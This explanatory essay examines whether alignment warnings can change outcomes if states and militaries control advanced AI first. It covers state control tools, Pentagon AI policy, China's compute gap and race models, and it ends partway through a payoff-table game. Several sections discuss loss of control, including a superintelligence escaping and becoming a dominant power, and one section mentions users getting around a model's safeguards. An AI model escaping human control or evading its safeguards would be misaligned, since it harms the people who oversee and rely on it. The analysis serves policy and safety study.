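# Can warnings from AI alignment researchers change outcomes if states and militaries control advanced AI first?

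## The argument and its premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as a competent human. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. It is a separate question whose goals the system should pursue, and that question is pressing when the developer answers to a military.

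Many people who work on alignment fear loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Definitions of the term vary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades the problem by severity. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and harm occurs at scale, though the institute expects people to lose control gradually. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security studies centre in Beijing, found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. It found that in general Chinese usage the term means either that a thing stops operating by its rules or by human wishes, or that people lose their hold over it.

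The alignment community consists of the researchers, organisations and advocates who work on alignment or warn that it may fail. Their warnings, made through open letters, testimony and books, are meant to change what powerful people believe, while their technical research is meant to supply methods. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers topics including tests of AI systems, estimates of the risk of losing control, and ways to specify a system's purpose and check that the finished system fulfils it.

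Some critics think that this community has overlooked the state. They draw on the German sociologist Max Weber, often without naming him. His *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defined the state as the community that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a territory. Anyone else may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber also described how modern states gained this position. Monarchs took armies, offices and funds from the people who had held them in their own right, until a single head controlled them all. On that view, a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time) is one more private holder of something the state will want. But Weber defined the state by its means and expressly refused to define it by its ends, so his definition helps explain why a state could take control of AI but can't be used to predict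 whether it would, or what it would do next.

### The four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. States will come to see advanced AI as decisive for power.
2. States can take over its development or direct it.
3. States will put advantage over their rivals before alignment.
4. Warnings from the alignment community will not change this, or will make it worse.

Conclusion: warnings, and perhaps safety research as well, deserve lower priority than the community gives them.

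The technology analyst Ben Thompson published much of this argument in March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic, the frontier lab that makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense over military use of those models. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he argued that only nation states matter as agents and that their relative power comes from their ability to coerce. In a passage quoted by Gruber (2026), Thompson wrote that Anthropic could either accept a subservient position and leave decisions about use to Congress and the President, or have the government destroy the company or remove its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to a summary of his views in TBPN Digest (2026), he also accused the alignment community of dorm-room theorising that ignored where power comes from. The economics writer Noah Smith discussed the same dispute in Noahpinion's *If AI is a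 weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. In the version carried by Asia Times, he described it as an inevitable conflict between the nation-state and the corporation.

Specialists disagree about premise 1. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", a claim that *Against racing to AGI* quotes to rebut. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, treats it as an open question whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance at all or would mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands. If AGI mainly spreads the means of destruction, a government has strong reason to take control of it to keep it from everyone, and beating a particular rival matters less. That would strengthen premise 2 and weaken premise 3.

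The critics and the people they criticise largely agree on premise 2. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the companion site to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends a state ban on the development of superintelligence. It argues that a ban would be practicable because cutting-edge AI requires an extraordinary number of specialised chips and huge amounts of electricity. Such a ban depends on the state's monopoly on force, so it seems wrong to say that this part of the community has overlooked that monopoly. It disagrees with the critics about how states will use their force.

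Premise 3 simplifies by attributing a single order of priorities to "states". Gruber complained that Congress had no part in the Anthropic affair, so "the state" in that case meant the executive branch. One participant in *Should we nationalize AI development?*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote of government that "the current problem is ignorance, not indifference". If that is right, premise 3 describes officials who have not yet heard the researchers' case.

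The step to premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Even a government that ranks advantage over its rivals above everything else has to estimate whether a given system would deliver that advantage or escape its control, and a warning can change that estimate without changing the government's priorities. Katzke and Futerman (2024) rely on similar reasoning. They start from the two assumptions that might motivate a race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put survival first, and argue that under these assumptions a race would raise the risk of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Real governments may not reason this well, but that would have to be an additional premise, because premises 1 to 3 do not contain it.

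### The argument before 2014

The reasoning predates Anthropic. The philosopher David Chalmers recorded an early version in a footnote to a 2010 paper. He had asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the military might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better successors. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would make it more likely that a foreign power would build it first. One conversation is weak evidence about governments, but these cadets and staff still expected the military to go ahead after the danger had been explained to them.

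Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described a scenario in which a state launches an "AI Manhattan Project" and gains sole access to advanced systems for a few months or years. The state then starts an intelligence explosion, which multiplies the speed of its research, so a rival's lag of a few months becomes a lag of many technological generations. Unlike an edge in drones, a gap that large might let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed opponent. This possibility gives states a strong incentive to push research forward and to keep any system capable of an explosion under government control.

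Shulman and Armstrong cautioned that history offers little evidence of whether leaders would pursue a decisive weapon despite a serious chance of global catastrophe. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations indicated that this was extremely improbable, so leaders never had to make that choice.

The essayist Brian Tomasik combined these premises in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013, last updated 2016). He thought that the militaries of powerful countries, unless they were very naive, would not let AI research proceed in private indefinitely. In the version posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, he expected the US military at some point to confiscate the project "from Google or Goldman Sachs" if it was not secretly ahead already. The later text replaces Goldman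 Sachs with Facebook. He allowed for exceptions: an unforeseen leap in capability, developers who stayed hidden, or a move to a safe-haven country.

In the discussion under the LessWrong post, one participant argued that governments already stop private parties from selling advanced military arms and would use the same power to ban private development of AGI. Since governments are also not totally ineffective at building things, the participant thought they could plausibly build the first AGI, but conceded that companies might move too fast for the ban to stop them. Another participant replied that this assumes a government that recognises AGI as a security threat, "which is not a given". The exchange is speculation by forum users, but it contains premises 1 and 2 and the main objection to each.

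### Three meanings of "states first"

Tomasik concluded in the updated essay that governments would ultimately control AI development "or at least partner closely with Google". The argument requires different premises for government control than for a partnership.

A state might build the system itself, as the United States built the atomic bomb. This scenario requires the strongest versions of premises 1 and 2, because the government would have to grasp the stakes before anyone had a finished system, and then assemble more money, computers and staff than the companies. Tomasik's update cites Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that governments would probably have more resources than any private company once they took the matter seriously. A participant in the LessWrong thread doubted that the government could attract the staff, and guessed that many top engineers would rather earn $150,000 at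 Google than $200,000 working for the US government. Premises 3 and 4 are most plausible if a state builds the system alone and in secret, since outside researchers would then have little contact with the people making decisions.

Someone in the thread answered the staffing point by suggesting that governments might use private contractors. The state would then command private builders by contract, law or threat. Premise 2 would require only coercion, which Weber's monopoly provides, and the state would not have to recognize the stakes until the systems had shown what they can do. According to TBPN Digest, Thompson distinguishes AI from the bomb on this ground, because the Manhattan Project began inside government while AI is starting in private companies. The argument still needs premise 3, since the builders would now follow the state's priorities. But the labs' safety staff may well keep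 their jobs under this arrangement, which makes the conclusion about research harder to reach.

Or the state might only be the first to use advanced AI at scale, as a customer. Premise 1 can then be reduced to the claim that the technology is useful, and premise 2 hardly matters, because the state can buy the technology. Premise 3 then covers only haste and recklessness in use. The developer has already trained the model, so any warning or finding that reached the developer in time has had its effect. Military purchases of AI are evidence for this modest claim, but some critics cite them as proof of a much larger one, that states are taking over AI development.

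### Futility and perversity

Premise 4 joins two claims with an "or", and the two are in tension. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) sorted the arguments that opponents of reform have used since the French Revolution. The futility thesis holds that an attempted change leaves the deep structures of society untouched. The perversity thesis holds that the attempt moves society in the opposite direction from the one intended. Hirschman observed that it is difficult to argue both about the same movement, and that different critics generally make them. His labels help identify what a critic has to show, but they do not refute the critic, since some reforms are futile and some backfire.

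*Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, by the pseudonymous essayist A. Nobody, makes a strong form of the futility argument: governments will seek control of AGI for power rather than align it, and secret military projects will outlast any treaty. The same essay holds that someone could develop AGI in a basement, beyond any central control. That would also make warnings to governments futile, but it denies premise 2, so a critic cannot combine it with the first argument.

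James Miller posted a more careful version of the argument in the LessWrong discussion, in an excerpt from his book *Singularity Rising*. He argues that rival nations might understand that haste could produce a world-destroying machine and desperately want an agreement, yet still proceed at full speed because each fears what the other will do if it holds back. In this scenario everyone believes the warning, but it doesn't change the outcome. An answer to Miller therefore has to show that rivals can hold back despite this fear, not just that officials will listen.

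The perversity argument appears in the same thread. One participant wrote, "One can't warn of the dangers of AI, without bragging of their power," and wondered whether a warning would raise or lower the chance of disaster. Another thought governments might overlook AI until too late, and added that if this seemed to be happening, "we should probably encourage it". Tomasik heard a similar worry from a friend, who feared that talk of an arms race would start the race earlier and leave less time to prepare. He took it seriously enough to consult people privately before posting. In the essay he tentatively favored speaking publicly. He argued that the basic idea was already in popular films, that governments cannot design verification (the means of checking that parties keep an agreement) for a technology they do not understand, and that states that think about the problem decades ahead are less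 likely to panic.

These two versions of premise 4 need opposite evidence. Perversity requires that officials hear the warning and act on it, even if all they take from it is that AI is powerful. Every documented case of a warning that sped up a state programme therefore counts against the claim that states ignore warnings. The two versions also have different practical implications, since a futile warning only takes time its authors could have used for something else, so a quick one does little harm, while a perverse warning is worse than silence however little effort it takes. A critic can hold both versions only by applying them to different cases, for instance by saying that early warnings alert a government that had not noticed AI, while later ones reach a government already committed to the race.

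### What the argument leaves out about research

Premises 1 to 4 concern persuasion and do not mention technical research, which works in a different way. To conclude from them that safety research deserves less effort, a critic needs a further premise that uptake will be close to zero in a state-led project. Uptake here is the chance that those who build or use advanced AI apply a given safety finding, and a state-led project is one that a government owns, commands or directs.

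That is not obvious, because a state that wants advantage from an AI system wants the system to do as it is told, and alignment in the sense defined above is a large part of that. However, Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that some of the trade-offs between speed and safety are built into the technology. More computing power lets AI systems run faster or in greater numbers, which speeds up progress but also makes it infeasible for humans to supervise them in detail. In a race, a method that takes no extra time might be widely adopted, while no one might adopt a method that depends on close human supervision. The missing premise could therefore be true of only some research.

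Tomasik expected governments to end up in control and an arms race to make them careless, but he did not draw the critics' conclusion. He still suspected that technical work like that done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, had higher expected value than efforts at international cooperation. He gave no calculation, but he did compare one use of effort with another. Any claim about priorities requires such a comparison, and premises 1 to 4 do not include one.

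## Who builds advanced AI now, and how a state could take control

As of late 2026, private companies in the United States, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the strongest AI models. Chinese companies are some months behind, and neither country's military has shown a comparable model of its own. Premises 1 and 2 are therefore predictions that governments will come to see this technology as decisive for power and will be able to take it from the companies or tell them what to do with it.

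### Chips, money and staff

Frontier training needs data centres full of specialised chips, so ownership of those sites is a reasonable guide to who could build which systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. By its figures, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Company sites such as Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus have each been the largest at some point.

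Chinese companies have much less computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of the largest AI sites in China, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to identify the cooling units on each roof, and estimated from these how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, 286 megawatts in all, and three of the four appeared to be running. They used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips the buildings probably held. They estimated the total computing power as equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

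The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 36,000 to 141,000 at 90% confidence, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. According to Epoch's list of record holders, the largest site in the world had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, so Horinger is roughly as large as the leader was more than two years earlier. Cottier and Bye think that two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

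The gap starts with chip production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes and found that Huawei is set to produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. That would imply a gap of more than 200 to one, so the two estimates can't be of quite the same thing, but both put China far behind.

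What the militaries own is harder to quantify. The best evidence for the United States is a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, plans to "leverage the hundreds of billions in private sector capital investment" in American AI. The memorandum mentions "substantial" funding from the department itself but gives no total for its AI budget, chips or specialists. The department would have less reason to rely on private investment if its own resources were comparable. For scale, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of that one Chinese site at $6.4 billion, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing capacity of the Huawei site.

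The memorandum also orders the department to use special hiring and pay powers and gives each component 60 days to submit a plan for recruiting AI talent. The state gets some expertise from AI company staff as well. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic has placed software engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, to help with cyber operations against China. The same article finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in China's military-industrial complex.

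Either military could have a secret programme. But a frontier-scale site needs hundreds of megawatts and extensive, visible cooling equipment, and analysts could apply the method they used on Horinger to a government building. A secret Chinese project would also have to compete for the country's scarce chips. Smaller projects would be easier to hide, but for now they would be less likely to produce the strongest models.

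### What the Pentagon has ordered

The January memorandum is mostly about adopting AI quickly. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader and six months to give users a first demonstration. Three are about fighting. Swarm Forge tries out new ways of fighting with and against AI, Agent Network develops AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours, and Project Grant is about deterrence. The other two bring AI into the department's daily work, including GenAI.mil, which is meant to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading American models at all levels of classification.

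Hegseth also told the department that it should be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made vendors' ability to support this a primary criterion for future purchases. Within 180 days, every contract for AI services was to include language permitting "any lawful use", because he wanted models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not in statute. The memorandum lists testing and evaluation among the possible "blockers", alongside contracting and hiring rules.

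One sentence plainly supports premise 3, that states will put advantage over their rivals before alignment. In Hegseth's judgement, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But the passage is about how fast to deploy models that companies have already trained and released, where imperfect alignment would usually mean an unreliable tool. It would be a stretch to read the sentence as a considered judgement about superintelligence. The unclassified text never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It does not order anyone to train a frontier model, nor does it take up a congressional commission's 2024 call for an AGI Manhattan Project.

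So the memorandum supports a moderate form of premise 1. Hegseth expects AI to "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" and repeatedly describes a race. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report a matching plan to run commercial models such as Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, on the department's classified and unclassified networks. One would expect this from an organisation that considers AI a very important military technology, but it is weaker evidence that the Pentagon considers AGI a decisive one.

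U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence law, required the defence secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services are members. The committee must write policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" (AGI), forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, and assess whether adversaries are pursuing it. It must also propose guardrails, including ways for humans to override an AI system. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part open to the public.

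That is a planning body, and the law gives it no authority to build anything. The same law also requires a standard way of assessing the models the department already uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. An amendment put to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would add a duty to prepare the Pentagon for the national security implications of AGI. These provisions suggest that at least some people in the US defence establishment are aware of the subject.

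Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026, with the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its members. The task force is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead and to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. It has the most suggestive name of these bodies but is probably the least informative. Trump has been trying to use "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, and nothing in the announcement commits the task force to planning for systems far more capable than humans.

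### What the Chinese state wants

American advocates of a state project often assume that China already has one. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt this. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and write that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors have constructed and promoted almost the entire story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

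Chinese policy documents fit that reading. According to the Cairo Review article, the slogan "AI Plus" means spreading AI through industry, services, government and science, and "self-reliant and controllable" means reducing dependence on foreign technology while keeping important systems governable. Both are goals for an economy that uses AI widely, and neither requires the world's most capable model. Chinese scholars of military AI discuss superintelligence, but they treat it as a longer-term risk and rank it behind autonomous weapons and strategic instability.

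A former Pentagon official takes the opposite view in the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*. The speaker recalls seeing *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book on machine learning, on the shelf behind Xi Jinping during his New Year's address in 2018. The department's leadership took this as a clear sign of what was at stake, and the speaker argues that Beijing wants AI dominance as the foundation of a new international order. The book is weak evidence for that. The speaker's other point, that Chinese researchers have adapted American open-source AI for military use, is more substantial, but it shows an interest in applications, which nobody disputes.

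The case that China isn't racing also has a weakness, because it relies on what China does in public. A government that was behind in chips would have good reason to keep quiet about a race it might lose. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 news report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, and they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. On present evidence, the Chinese state mainly wants applications and independence from foreign suppliers, and whatever it wants privately, it has far less hardware to pursue it with.

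### The means of control, from weakest to strongest

A government that doesn't build advanced AI can still direct the companies that do. US officials have at least seven ways to direct them, and are already using several.

**Informal monitoring** begins when officials suspect that something important is happening. In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025), the alignment researcher Seth Herd imagines a couple of people visiting each leading lab to say that their bosses would like to follow its progress unofficially. The lab has no obligation to cooperate, but it knows what could come next. An executive order of June 2026 came close to this scenario by creating a voluntary route through which labs can give the government access to new models 30 days before release. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives now believe that officials expect such access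 whether or not the law requires it. Monitoring fails if a lab conceals its progress or if the officials can't interpret what they see.

Informal pressure can extend from monitoring a model to restricting access to it. Also in mid-2026, the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing, had reportedly alerted officials. Anthropic held that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The episode left it unclear who had the authority to decide. According to The Cairo Review, cloud companies, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the process.

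**Procurement** lets an agency set terms when it buys, as Hegseth did with "any lawful use". A company that wants the contract has to accept them, but one that doesn't need it may refuse, which is how Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began. The more a lab depends on government money, the more control this gives the government. The terms apply only to the uses the contract covers, so a lab can accept them and still train its next model as it likes.

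Once work is classified, the government can decide who does it. Employees need **security clearances**, which subject them to background checks and bind them to secrecy, and a lab with a large classified business would have to organise its staff around them. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, so a lab with many foreign researchers would have to divide its workforce or lose part of it. Researchers who never do classified work don't need clearances. The government has so far taken a lighter approach to the security of the labs themselves. Lawfare reports that the 2026 defence law directs the NSA to develop guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states.

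**Export controls** apply when a technology with military uses might leave the country. Companies must obtain a licence before they ship chips abroad, and officials could extend this requirement to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. These controls have had large effects, and Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to them. But the government can easily loosen them. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Export controls also do little to direct a US lab that develops and sells its models at home.

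**Classification** would be a much heavier burden. It applies when officials judge that disclosure would damage national security, and it makes unauthorised disclosure a crime. In the United States it normally covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it would cover work that labs do under government contract but would not automatically reach their private research. A new statute could change that, as the Atomic Energy Act did for nuclear research. Herd includes this act in a chatbot-drafted list of legal precedents, as a case of control before specific weapons existed. But the act dates from 1946, a year after Hiroshima, so it is a poor example of a government acting before anyone had demonstrated the danger. Secrecy also works badly for methods that researchers have already published.

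The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the president intervene in private industry for national defence, and could be used to give government orders priority for computing capacity. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the act to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. Any president can end duties imposed by executive order, though a future president could restore them just as quickly.

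Last, a state could take **ownership**. This can mean a minority stake, like the one the Trump administration took in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 Trump showed interest in stakes in the leading AI labs. The most extreme form is seizure, which would give the government authority over training, release and use at once. The Cairo Review lists events that might make seizure conceivable: a recognised approach to superintelligence, a catastrophic cyber or biological incident, a major military crisis, the government losing sight of what the labs are doing, or a geopolitical shock. Seizure would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that courts could not settle quickly. It could also fail if researchers resigned.

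The Chinese government has different tools and less need to seize labs. It can use party channels, cybersecurity reviews, compulsory registration of models, state-owned partners and the allocation of computing power to make a private lab behave like a national asset. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and expects Beijing to nationalise a lab only if it became indispensable and unmanageable. The article adds that Beijing can force a lab to cooperate but not to do good research, and that a lab that loses its best engineers to bureaucracy may fall behind however much state computing power it receives.

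### Why a single government project is unlikely

In soft nationalization, a government gains increasing control of private AI labs through contracts, rules and threats, without taking ownership of them. Those who expect this think the US government would turn to a consolidated national project only as a last resort, because it can get what it wants by easier means. Its main interests are military and intelligence uses, cybersecurity, and keeping the technology from rivals. Each requires control over some part of a lab's work, which a specific rule or contract can provide. Owning the lab would add legal and political problems and make the government responsible for consumer products that the military doesn't want to run.

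The Manhattan Project began inside government, but a government AI project would also have to absorb an existing private industry. That industry has attracted enormous private investment, and several of its labs belong to some of the world's largest corporations, whose other businesses depend on the models. Taking a lab from such a company would wreck its strategy and hurt its shareholders, who would fight the move in court and in Congress. US policymakers also tend to credit private competition for the American lead in AI. For much the same reasons, The Cairo Review expects the AI industry to become something like the defence industry, with private ownership, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis.

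This case is persuasive about governments that are moderately worried, but less so about a government that believes superintelligence is close, because most of the obstacles are drawbacks that a government will accept if it is frightened enough. Using enough of the available tools together might also amount to nationalization in all but name. The disagreement with people who expect a Manhattan Project is therefore partly about what officials will come to believe, and how suddenly. If officials' concern grows over several years, they will try the milder tools first, and the results will influence whether they go further.

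### Herd's case that some control is close to certain

Herd agrees that a takeover is improbable but thinks this matters less than people assume. In an earlier short post, *Governments will take control of AGI before it’s ASI, right?*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues that a government can control AGI without building it. Because the government has a monopoly on force, it would only need to send a couple of armed officials to tell a company that it must include the government in every important decision. If the laws needed changing, Congress would change them. Moving abroad wouldn't free the company, he says, because the government there could do the same.

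Herd's argument depends on someone in government noticing the implications of AGI in time. He thinks politicians could well miss them until it is too late, but he answers "No way" to the idea that everyone in national security could miss them too. One commenter objected that the technology companies might be able to defend themselves, since they control what voters read and could punish politicians who moved against them. Herd replied that this might protect Google and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't control media.

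The longer essay from 2025 is more cautious. Herd finds that governments have had mixed results containing earlier technologies. They dramatically slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, moderately slowed that of missile technology, and failed to control cryptography. AI models resemble cryptography in one important way, since both are software that can be copied. Herd concludes that nobody knows whether governments will control AGI early enough to limit how many projects have it, or whether it would be good if they did. He also says he has no expertise in government or law. His argument that a government could impose its will on a company within its borders doesn't need much legal expertise, but he relied on chatbots for his claim that existing statutes would be enough, which does need it.

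### Whether governments will notice in time

The most serious objection to Herd is about timing. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. If AI systems then began to improve themselves quickly, a government might become alarmed only when there was little left to control. Herd accepts this reasoning but thinks progress would have to be very fast for a company to escape a motivated government that controls the place where its staff live.

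Events in 2026 partly answer the objection. Congress has ordered planning for AGI, the White House has arranged early access to new models, and officials have restricted a model that its developer considered ready for release. The government is paying attention, but to particular dangers. The June order is mainly about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, the Fable 5 restriction followed a report that users could get around safeguards, and the January memorandum is about military advantage. None of these actions required anyone to believe that humans could lose control of an AI system. Officials might keep tightening control over how models are used while overlooking what the labs are training.

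According to a mid-2026 Cairo Review article, models able to improve themselves without human help might be less than a year away. The Pentagon's steering committee doesn't have to report until the end of January 2027, and its legal mandate expires at the end of 2027. If the forecast is roughly right, the official plan for AGI could arrive at about the same time as AGI itself. The government would still have time to seize a data centre, but very little time to learn how to judge whether the system inside was safe.

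This objection doesn't help critics of the alignment community much. If governments notice too late, premise 2 fails, and companies will make the decisions that matter. Many alignment researchers work at those companies, and their warnings can reach decision-makers most easily there.

### Which version of "states first" the evidence supports

There is no public sign that either state is building the most advanced AI itself, and the distribution of chips makes a secret attempt unlikely. The US government is a customer, and often not the first to get a new model. Hegseth's target is to deploy models within 30 days of their *public* release, so ordinary subscribers could have a model before the military does. The exceptions are in cyber operations. By June 2026 the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had withheld from the general public, to look for vulnerabilities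 in Chinese networks.

Evidence that states command private AI builders is growing but uneven. The US government now has a say in when some models are released and who may use them, mostly through voluntary arrangements and improvised pressure. The Chinese government has had stronger ways to direct its companies for longer, but those companies have much weaker hardware. Premise 2 therefore holds in its modest form, since both governments can direct the labs in their territory and have begun to do so. Neither appears to direct how a frontier lab trains its models or what safety research it does.

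## Why states race, and how beliefs about danger change the race

Even if no government wanted a race, states could put advantage over their rivals before alignment, as premise 3 predicts, because each has to guess what the others will do with a technology that might threaten its survival.

### The security dilemma and offensive realism

In a security dilemma, a term the scholar John Herz coined in 1950, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The dilemma is most severe when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and when attack is easier than defence. AI meets the first condition, since a government can use the same model to patch its own networks or to break into a rival's. A data centre that Washington considers defensive can therefore look to Beijing like preparation for an attack. Rendall and colleagues add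 that analysts cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

It is less clear whether AI makes attack easier. Some analysts worry that it could locate an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the opponent unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. James Fearon, in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, argues that the opponent could thwart this with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

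The political scientist John Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism makes a race look almost unavoidable. As Snyder describes the theory in *Mearsheimer's World*, no authority stands above states, so they are locked in a limitless struggle in which each seeks security by gaining more power. Tinnirello applies the theory to AI in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*. On this reasoning, no world government could protect a state from a rival with superintelligence, and no state can be sure what its rival would do with it. The rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, so the safest course is to develop superintelligence first. A state that thinks this way has little reason to follow the principle, which Tinnirello quotes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that superintelligence should be developed only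 for the benefit of all humanity.

Loss of control is a problem for the theory, because more power makes a state more secure only if the state can direct that power. A superintelligence that escaped would be a new rival, stronger than any government, and Rendall and colleagues write that it might itself become the hegemon. So even an offensive realist has reason to race only while the danger of losing control seems small enough. Defensive realists need less persuading not to race, since they think that states mainly want security and that bids for dominance tend to provoke resistance. Both schools treat a state as a single actor, which Slenzok counts as a flaw in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*. A president facing an election in two years may not weigh risks as a single, unified state would.

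### Why racers cut back on safety

Competition can push developers to take risks that all of them understand. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how, using a simple model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

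A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. When every team knows every other team's capability and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin Δ, the runner-up can still win by choosing a safety level just over Δ below the leader's level, s. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore does better by undercutting as long as s is above Δ/e. The leader wins by lowering its safety level to Δ/e, where the runner-up gives up. A narrow lead (small Δ) over a hated rival (large e) leaves very little safety,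 but a leader whose margin is at least e can take every precaution.

Their most surprising result is that information can raise the danger. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everyone knows everything. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and when capabilities are public, a close rival forces even the strongest team to cut corners. When e and µ are both 0.5, ignorance is still the safest, with a 50% risk, but public knowledge (67%) is safer than private knowledge (78%).

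Enmity and the number of teams also affect the risk. Halving enmity (e) in the first example lowers the 33% and 42% risks to 19% and 23%. Increasing the number of ignorant teams from two to five raises the risk from zero to 60%.

The information in this model is about capability. Every team in the model already knows exactly how much risk it is taking, so the result isn't evidence that warnings about loss of control do harm. The result applies more directly to claims about how close a rival is. A report that China is only months behind could lead American developers to drop precautions, whereas the estimates of its chip shortage would let them be more careful.

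### An illustrative game between two states

The teams in that model can't choose to stay out of the race. In the following game, two states have that choice, with numbers invented for illustration. If both hold back, each gets 5. If one wins the race and stays in control of its system, the winner gets 10 and the loser 0. If the system escapes control, both get −10. This has probability p if one state races and p + 0.1 if both do, because competition makes them less careful. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

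| A state's average payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 5 | −10p |
| **It races** | 10 − 20p | 3.5 − 15p |

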